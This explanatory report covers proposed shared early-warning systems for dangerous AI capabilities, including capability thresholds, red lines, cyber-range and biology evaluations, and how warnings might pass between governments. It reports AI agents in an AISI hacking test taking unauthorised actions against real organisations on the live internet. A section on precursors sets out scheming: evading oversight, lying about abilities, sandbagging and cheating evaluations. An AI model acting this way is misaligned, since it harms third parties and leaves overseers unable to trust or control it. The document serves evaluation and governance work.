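# Shared early-warning systems for dangerous AI capabilities

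## What an early-warning system for AI would do

A shared early-warning system for dangerous AI capabilities would alert several governments and AI laboratories when an AI model is approaching, or has reached, an ability that could do severe harm, before that harm happens. Such abilities include expert-level help with biological weapons and large-scale hacking. As of December 2026, nobody has built such a system, but parts of one exist. Government institutes test new models and compare methods with each other, and some laboratories let them test models before release under voluntary agreements.

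The concern is frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The same model that fixes a spreadsheet may also be able to find a security flaw in a bank's software, and its developer may not have planned for this ability or even noticed it. Developers and governments therefore rely on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

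Evaluators compare a model's abilities with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the model could contribute to severe harm unless its developer adds safeguards. Safeguards keep people from using a model's dangerous abilities. They include training the model to refuse, filtering requests, watching for suspicious accounts and limiting who gets access. A red line is a stricter limit. It marks a capability, behaviour or use that the parties agree must not occur, even with safeguards.

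OpenAI has a threshold for hacking capability that it calls "Critical". As the company explained in September 2026, a model can reach it in either of two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks, at every level of severity and without human help. Or it can devise a new kind of attack on well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out this level for an unreleased model, Astra. On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's first to meet the Critical threshold, with much stronger protections against harmful hacking. Crossing the threshold therefore led to more safeguards but did not stop the release. If governments had agreed to treat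 the same level as a red line, the release would have been a breach.

### An example: attacking a network without human help

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced AI, tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks that a model has to take over. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the model, made by the American company Anthropic, became the first to complete the whole attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

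AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

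AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, since safeguards can fail and anyone who steals the model can remove them. However, the results do not measure what an ordinary customer could get the public version to do.

### Warning of a capability and reporting an incident

The Zero Energy result is a capability warning. It comes from a test that harmed nobody outside it, and it is useful because it gives other people time to prepare. An incident report describes something an AI system did in the world, either as it happens or afterwards. A serious incident is one in which an AI system caused or nearly caused severe harm. Warnings and incident reports call for different evidence and different responses. People who receive a capability warning have to decide how likely the harm is and what to do in advance, whereas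 an incident report requires people to contain the problem and find out what went wrong.

Public debate often confuses dangerous capabilities with incidents, which was easy to do in the summer of 2026 because several incidents happened during capability tests. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* summarises one of them. AISI had set AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) a hacking challenge and run it 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took action on the live internet against real people and organisations, which no one had authorised. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Although the test was meant to measure ability, AISI handled the result as an incident too. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests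 and tightened internet access before resuming most of its work. OpenAI also had to distinguish a model's capabilities from an incident. Other OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's August announcement about Astra's abilities said that Astra had played no part in the attack.

A warning can also come months before the events it predicts. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform hacking within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that by late September software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen AI-assisted attacks increase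 since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

The attacks matched the warning only loosely. According to the NCSC, the attackers were exploiting old, familiar weaknesses, largely with freely available hacking software and cheap open models, and their tools gave them no new capability. The sequence of events still supports the narrower conclusion that a government that waited for incident reports before preparing would have had little evidence to act on for most of the summer.

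### Where the idea came from

The idea of using model tests as an early warning goes back to May 2023, when *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out how it might work. Its 21 authors came from twelve institutions, including three leading laboratories (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), several universities, and non-profits such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alignment Research Center. The news site The Decoder reported at the time that Google DeepMind was presenting the work as a proposal for an "early warning system for novel AI risks".

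"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defines extreme risks as risks of harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption of the political order. It recommends dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause such harm, and alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to. It also recommends the cautious rule of treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues its own goals.

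The developer would test a model at every stage, from before training until after release. Before a large training run, it would test weaker models, both earlier releases and small experimental ones, and try to forecast what the bigger model could do. During the run, it would repeat the tests at regular intervals. A bad enough result would be a reason to delay or pause training, and then to study the cause, change the training method or settle for a smaller model. Before release, outside researchers and independent auditors would test the model alongside the developer's own staff, possibly for a minimum period set by regulation. The developer would then release the model gradually and keep testing it, because users discover new ways to use a model and developers keep updating it.

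The last element was a structured process for developers to report worrying test results to other developers, third parties or regulators. Shevlane and colleagues called this "incident reporting", although it covered test results that had harmed nobody, so the confusion between warnings and incidents dates from the original proposal. They also warned that a rival who learns of a dangerous capability learns how good the competitor's model is, and may rush its own release. As one possible remedy, they suggested that developers report only when a model crosses certain thresholds, which could be set high, and hold back further detail until deployment. That would protect commercial secrets, but it would defeat much of the purpose of a warning, because the news would arrive when the dangerous model already existed.

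The paper acknowledges that tests miss some capabilities. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps greatly improved its performance. No test in those months would have measured its full ability, because nobody knew how to bring it out.

Since 2023, governments have founded institutes that test AI models for dangerous capabilities, and laboratories have adopted thresholds like OpenAI's. Regular reporting of test results across borders is still a proposal.

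### The organisations involved

Laboratories hold the models, write most of the thresholds and run the first tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in the United States, and Moonshot AI is one of the main Chinese developers. Outside evaluators are independent organisations that test models with a laboratory's permission. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's technical safety document for the model, has sections on outside tests by AISI and by one such organisation, Apollo Research.

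AISI is a national institute, meaning a government body that evaluates advanced AI. Its American counterpart is CAISI, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which by October 2026 had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Neither is a security agency like the NCSC, which is part of the British intelligence service GCHQ and advises organisations on defending their computers.

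The institutes meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* dates the Network to November 2024 and lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The new name fits its work on how to test well. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the Network's first guidance document in July. The guidance covers topics such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable, which is useful to a warning system, but it supplies no procedure for sending a warning. The members also have their own interests. CAISI (2026) undertook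 to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions as well as for sound measurement.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, synthesizes the scientific evidence on AI in general, giving governments a common body of evidence. Its advisory panel was nominated by 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU. An early warning would have to concern one particular model and arrive within days or weeks.

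### The chain a warning has to pass through

An early-warning system needs seven things to turn the discovery of a dangerous ability into a useful reaction: threshold, test, judgement, comparison, access, alert and response. Somebody has to turn a feared harm into a threshold precise enough to test. Testers have to draw out the model's full ability, or a dangerous model may look harmless. The results will seldom be clear-cut, so somebody has to judge whether they justify an alert. Institutes elsewhere need to be able to compare those results with their own, or they will have little reason to believe them. The laboratory has to grant access to the model and report what it knows while there is still time to act. The alert then has to reach people in other governments who have the authority to act, and those people need a response ready.

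Strength in one link does not make up for weakness in another. An excellent test is no use as a warning if the testers first see the model after its release, and a prompt alert achieves nothing if the recipient has no plan. If, for illustration, each of the seven links worked 90% of the time and failed independently, the whole chain would work about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). Perfecting one link would raise that only to 53%. Real failures would not be independent, since a laboratory that refuses access will probably also be slow to report, but the example shows why better tests alone would not amount to a warning system.

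Each step also takes time, and there may not be much of it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models performed well above both trends. Suppose that governments set a warning line, the test result that triggers an alert, at half the task length they regard as dangerous. On the February trend, models would reach the dangerous length 4.7 months after the alert, and all the testing, judging and telling would have to happen in that time.

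Britain has already carried out a version of the last few steps domestically. Constantin reported that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in mid-November, before the model's launch. AISI published the results on 1 December, and the NCSC issued a public call to action the same day, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Officials may have shared warnings privately before then, but the public alert came about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model.

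### Why one country's system may not be enough

A few countries build frontier models, and people use them nearly everywhere. An attacker in a third country can use an American or Chinese model against a hospital in Kenya, and the Kenyan institute's tests would give no warning unless the institute had access to that model.

Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, illustrates the problem. AISI and CAISI tested it together in July 2026, and CAISI (2026) reported that it was well behind the best American models. In The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for those models. On a test of building software attacks, it never gained full control over what the target runs, the most serious outcome, while the American models did so on about half the tasks. But it completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, three months after AISI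 had reported the first model to do so, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by 27 July, four days after the two institutes published their assessment. Once weights are public, anyone can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and no government can recall it.

The strongest models are American, so American testers would normally see a new capability first, and openly downloadable models would reach it only later. This is some reason to think a purely American system would cover most of the danger, but the delay is shrinking. In July 2026 AISI found that openly downloadable models trailed the frontier in hacking by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. The delay also helps other countries only if the American government tells them what it has found.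 China, where Moonshot built Kimi K3, is not a member of the Network, and the channel that the American and Chinese governments plan to open is for incidents.

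## Turning a feared harm into a threshold that can be tested

Before governments can warn each other about a dangerous model, they have to agree on what counts as dangerous. They fear deaths and economic damage, but a tester can only observe how a model performs on a task. Translating a harm into a task takes several steps, and reasonable people can choose differently at each one.

### From a harm to a test result

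Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the core of the method. The company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, for example through hacking, and sets its threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to lead to that harm.

The first step in deriving a threshold is to state the size of the harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident as severe harm. The extreme risks that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind were hundreds of times larger. An attack that disabled a region's hospital computers for weeks could reach OpenAI's figure but fall far short of theirs.

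The next step is to set out how the harm would happen. The attackers have to break into the hospitals' network, take over more machines, reach the systems that the wards depend on and disable them before anyone steps in. Somebody then has to judge which of these steps AI would change. Attackers can already buy malicious software, so help with that would add little. But few people can find an unknown flaw in a well-defended network and keep an intrusion going for days, and a model that did their work would let many more groups attempt such an attack. Evaluators would therefore test whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help, an ability close to OpenAI's Critical threshold.

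The last step is to name a result that testers can observe. For example, governments might agree that a model has the ability if it takes over a simulated network, with defences of a set standard, in at least three of ten attempts, on a fixed budget and without human help. AISI's cyber ranges already produce results in this form.

The weakest part of this derivation is the judgement about where AI matters, because it depends on a theory of what holds attackers back. A threshold for finding unknown flaws would have given no warning of the attacks that the NCSC saw in autumn 2026, which exploited known ones. OpenAI partly covers such attacks with a lower tier, which includes models that remove the bottlenecks to hacking on a larger scale. A shared system would need a threshold for each plausible route to harm, including routine ones.

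Testers learn more when a model fails a test than when it passes. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recommends choosing tasks that any model with the dangerous ability could do. If a model cannot do such a task, even after testers try hard to make it succeed, it very likely lacks the ability, but a model that can do the task may still lack it.

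OpenAI interprets its own tests the same way. Because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it tightened security and paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet the stricter rules, as OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains. OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level only on 1 September, after further tests.

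### Risk, capability and computing power

A threshold can also measure something other than capability. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts about the alternatives in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford, invited 379 people in autumn 2024, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts. The 166 who took part rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

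A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, which is what governments ultimately care about, but these are hard to estimate. Suppose that 1,000 groups a year would attempt a major cyberattack, and that a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected number of successful attacks rises from one a century to one a decade. If only 100 groups would try, both figures are ten times lower, and no test of the model can show how many groups there are. The experts agreed that the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk was a problem (an average of 1.23). Their average response was neutral (0.00) on whether a model that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically face a strict rule, such as a ban on release.

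A capability threshold depends only on what the model can do, not on the number of attackers, so an outside tester can check it. It fails when the theory behind it is wrong or when testers do not bring out the model's full ability. The experts favoured having such thresholds (1.13), but they agreed more strongly (1.21) that the limits of current tests make the thresholds hard to set and apply.

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American executive order, since rescinded, used 10²⁶. Developers can estimate the figure before they start, with a common approximation:

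training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold of 10²⁵. An inspector can check a developer's claim against the hardware. If 10,000 chips each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they need about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. Compute is easy to verify because it depends on chips, electricity and time, and nobody has to interpret the model's behaviour.

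Training compute is a poor guide to ability because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of it. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would match one that had needed 8 × 10²⁵ three years earlier, and a threshold fixed at the earlier figure would miss it. Developers can also improve a model after its main training by giving it tools or more computing time for each answer. A small model trained on specialised data can be dangerous in one field, which is why METR's template requires fuller testing of any model with special training on chemical or biological data, whatever its scores.

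In a public consultation that accompanied the survey, 25 of the 45 participants called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, while 19 valued it because regulators can apply it before a model is finished. The experts firmly agreed that nobody should use compute alone to decide that a model is unacceptable (1.20). They agreed less strongly with using it to select models for closer examination (0.68), and the private sector disagreed with everyone else on this point (−0.17 against 0.79).

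The sensible arrangement is for governments to decide how much risk they will accept, use that to set capability thresholds, and use compute to decide which models to test and when. Under METR's template, for example, a developer repeats its full evaluation when a model has used four times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) as the last model the developer tested, and at least every six months.

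### Looking for earlier signs

If testers notice a dangerous ability only once a model has it, the warning leaves no time to prepare. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), Pistillo and Stix of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research proposed watching for precursory capabilities, which are lesser abilities that a model needs before it can develop a dangerous one. They took the idea from event trees, the diagrams that nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold. In their analogy, a thief who wants to empty a vault has to pick the lock, which requires skill with tools, which requires being able to hold them.

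The "zoning taxonomy" sorts precursors into zones by how close each is to a red line. Its worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the mildest zones, the model can reason about itself, the people who can affect it and their oversight of it. In later zones, it can work out that it is less likely to succeed if people discover its goals, and that it would need to evade or weaken their oversight. After that, it can act on this reasoning by pursuing goals covertly and lying about its abilities and aims, at first only under weaker oversight and later even under strong oversight. In the red zone, it can cheat evaluations without anyone noticing.

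A developer would tell its national institute about a precursor as soon as internal tests revealed it, before releasing the model. This duty would be the same in every zone, but the institute would protect the information more strictly as the model approached the red line, and could mark it as controlled or classify it. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) adds that institutes would alert each other when a model reached a listed precursor, if the recipient could keep the information secure. Pistillo and Stix think this addresses the fear that test results would set off a race between laboratories. The institute is not a competitor and would keep the results confidential, so developers would have less reason to withhold details until release.

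The scheme assumes that precursors appear in a known order. This assumption is partly sound, because a model can hardly plan to undermine its overseers without understanding that they have power over it. Evaluators could check the order by looking among models they have already tested for any that passed a test for a later ability but failed a test for one it supposedly requires. Pistillo and Stix offer the scheming list only as an illustration and recommend that later versions connect the abilities in a network.

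A network would help because there may be more than one route to a dangerous capability. A thief who persuades a guard to open a vault doesn't need to know how to pick locks. Similarly, a model may be able to do without an ability that every human hacker needs, and a list based on human careers would then make the model seem safer than it is.

Even a correct order doesn't show how much time will pass between steps. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to solve the Zero Energy range and was at OpenAI's High level. GPT-6 Astra solved the range and reached Critical, the next level up. When one new model can advance that far, the lead time may be no longer than the gap between two rounds of testing.

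Another problem with the scheming example is that the ability to lie about one's capabilities (a form of sandbagging) appears in the middle of the list. Once a model has this ability, testers can no longer trust a poor score on anything further along, so an institute would have to treat this precursor as possibly the last reliable warning. These problems make precursors more useful for ruling out danger and prompting closer tests than for predicting when a model will become dangerous.

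### Three companies' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

For now, each laboratory reports against its own thresholds. The table compares three similar ones: the threshold for known types of weapon in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the middle of three tiers in OpenAI's governance framework, and Google DeepMind's critical level.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
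|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| What the help achieves | "Significantly" helps them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | "Meaningful" assistance that enables them to create a known threat | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
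| Compared with | No baseline given for this threshold | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Scale of harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, under the framework's general definition | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

These differences could change whether a model is judged to have crossed a threshold. A model that helped a chemistry graduate make a known agent but not release it could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's. An experienced scientist working alone with little money counts as a low-resourced actor for Google DeepMind but not as a novice for OpenAI. The baseline also matters, because the model's contribution looks smaller when the comparison includes better tools. Anthropic gives no baseline in this case, but for its separate threshold on novel weapons it suggests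 using a world with the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

None of the three wordings includes a success rate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's main safety policy, points out that OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Two laboratories could both report crossing such a threshold even if their results differed by a factor of 10,000.

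The companies also decide differently when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to flag a model that might reach the critical level before its next full assessment. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, found that Google DeepMind still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

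A foreign government learns little if it hears only that a laboratory has "crossed its biological threshold". To act on the news, it would need to know whom the model helps, what it helps them do, how often they succeed, and how well they would have done without the model. Laboratories could report these four facts in a common format even if they kept their own thresholds.

### What governments and scientists have asked for

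At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives as examples a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups with chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight through deception or by copying itself. The signatories hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

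The Paris summit produced no shared thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement. In August 2025, Schuett and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. A parallel promise by 16 companies at Seoul to publish safety frameworks had more effect. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. As a result, some developers have to publish and explain their thresholds, but nobody has made the thresholds match.

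The experts in the survey agreed that thresholds should be internationally harmonised (1.14) and that outsiders should be able to verify them (1.56, the highest score for any statement). They rejected leaving the task to companies alone (−1.43) and, less strongly, to governments alone (−0.42), and preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). The most awkward finding for a warning system is that private-sector respondents were lukewarm (0.5) about having companies notify an independent public body after a model crosses a capability threshold, while other respondents clearly wanted this (1.33).

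These figures are limited because the researchers did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that they were. The answers also date from 2024, long before any company declared that a model had crossed a threshold like OpenAI's Critical.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI parallel the catastrophic risks in a framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This is agreement on the categories of risk, and the threshold level within each category remains to be negotiated.

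Scientists from China and the West have gone further at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between them. In March 2024 they proposed five red lines, which Schuett and colleagues reproduce. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
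- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross one of the other lines

Later that year, in Venice, the group also called for early-warning thresholds, set at capability levels that suggest a model may be nearing a red line. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree internationally on clear and verifiable red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They had not done so by early December.

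The red lines would need a lot of work before anyone could test for them. No test could settle whether a system has "unduly" gained influence, because that is a matter of opinion. The line on cyberattacks is more concrete, but on a natural reading GPT-6 Astra has already crossed it. Governments that adopted it today would have to demand the model's withdrawal or reword the line to cover what a system does in the world rather than what it can do.

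### Vague wording and moving targets

Sceptics can object that negotiated thresholds will be vague, because vague words are easier to agree on, and that new models will soon make them obsolete. The companies' experience partly supports this. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), one revision had to clarify what "doubling" the pace of AI progress meant, because the term was ambiguous. In February 2026 the company reported that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Eleven days after the warning about Astra, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company needed an approach beyond its existing framework.

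One reply is that other industries also began with imperfect thresholds. *AI risk thresholds*, which the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wrote for the Paris summit, recommends interim thresholds in words, which experts would revise and turn into numbers where possible. It cites radiology and food safety, where expert consensus has filled in for missing experimental data. Another reply is to put the detail where it is easy to change. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposes that standards bodies draw up a common list of precursory capabilities, which company policies would adopt by reference. The list could then change without anyone having to renegotiate every policy.

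The Astra case also shows that a loosely worded threshold can still lead to action. "Many" and "well-protected" are imprecise terms, yet OpenAI applied them within days of seeing the test results. It then paused one of its main forms of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. The threshold was only partly responsible, because the attack on Hugging Face had just given the company another reason to slow down. OpenAI was also interpreting its own wording, and two governments that distrust each other would have more reason to argue over what such terms mean.

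A two-layer agreement seems most workable. Governments would define the harm, the kind of attacker and the baseline in terms that can last for years, and a technical body would decide which test results count and update them as models improve. METR's template already separates the two layers. For each dangerous ability, it lists a score below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the ability, and a second set of scores that the developer would expect from a model that had it. It also requires public reasons for any change. However, the technical body would largely decide when an alarm goes off, so governments would compete for influence over it.

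Laboratories have begun to look for a common measure themselves. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news summary of 1 December, reports that OpenAI wants all developers to show that their safeguards work before they pass agreed limits. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model reaches a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Like training compute, perplexity gives a single number for very different models but does not show whether a model can break into a hospital's computer systems. OpenAI did not specify the threshold level.

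## Testing whether a model has a dangerous capability

Evaluators check a model against a threshold in four main ways. They give it questions, set it tasks to complete on its own, ask experts to probe it by hand, or run an experiment that compares people who use the model with people who don't. The tests become more expensive and more realistic roughly in that order. Running a question set on every new model costs little, while the largest public laboratory trial in biology involved 153 paid novices over eight weeks.

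### Question sets

A question set is a fixed list of problems with known answers. Evaluators report the share the model gets right, often alongside human experts' scores. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models already beat experts on tests of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting.

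These scores may exaggerate how much a model would help a novice. Experts write the questions in technical language, and an expert can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. A novice may not be able to recognise the bad answer or improve the question. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but a novice may still fail to extract and use it.

A model may also have read the answers to published questions during training. OpenAI's Bio-Probe avoids this problem by using 21 unpublished experimental results, which the company collected from seven academics (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. A model that did this well could help researchers decide what to try next. With only 21 results, though, a few lucky estimates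 could change the score noticeably, and OpenAI calls the test exploratory.

### Automated tasks for agents

Evaluators can also give an AI agent a goal, a budget and a computer with tools, and let it work without help. A program usually checks the outcome. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives agents 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The agent has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it gets partial credit for milestones toward full control of the target.

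Biologists have begun to build tests of the same kind. In OpenAI's EUREKA-Bench, a model invents a method for a prediction problem in computational biology, and graders score the method's accuracy and novelty separately. In another test in the GPT-6.2 system card, the firm Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra carry out simulated laboratory work on three harmless stand-in organisms.

Success on such a task is better evidence than a correct answer to a question, because the model has done the whole job. But evaluators can only automate tasks whose outcome a program can check, which excludes much of what makes real work hard. The result also depends on how much computing the evaluators pay for. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing used during the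 test added about the same amount of progress, and the gains had not levelled off at the largest budget. A government that receives a score without the computing budget can't tell what an attacker with more money would get from the same model.

Some automated tests use real products instead of exercises. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, in which models attack real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%, and neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, Elite. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. This may be chance, or people may be poor judges of what is difficult for a model, which would be a problem for anyone setting warning thresholds by human standards of difficulty.

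### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get a model to do dangerous work, then judge the results. They can follow up a promising answer or change approach, which a fixed test does not allow. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led testing GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks from them. These results are close to the wording of OpenAI's Critical threshold, so they are more direct evidence that the model meets it than a score on any exercise.

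Failure is harder to interpret, because other experts might have succeeded, or the same ones might have with another week. Outsiders also have trouble repeating the work, since it depends so heavily on the testers' skill and judgement. These weaknesses matter most for novel biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model fell short of the threshold for helping to develop them. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, that conclusion rests mostly on how the model failed in red-teaming with experts and non-experts. The model's strategic judgement and ideas were below expert level, and its technical guidance was poorly calibrated. The reviewers knew of no automated test for this threshold newer than one from May 2026.

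### Controlled trials with people

A controlled trial measures uplift, which is how much a model changes what people can do. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, give only one group the model, set both groups the same tasks and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early test of this kind, which the company hoped could become a "tripwire" for further testing. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 student-level participants. Half of each group could use the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Each participant completed five written tasks covering the stages of creating a biological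 threat, from the first idea to release. Specialists marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly explain it. OpenAI treated a score of 8 as concerning, and more people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, but these differences were not significant either. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not know how large a gain would matter. Participants also had at most five hours and did no laboratory work, so the study measured access to information and did not test whether anyone could use it.

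Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory study with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, who attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out the methods, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and complete five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

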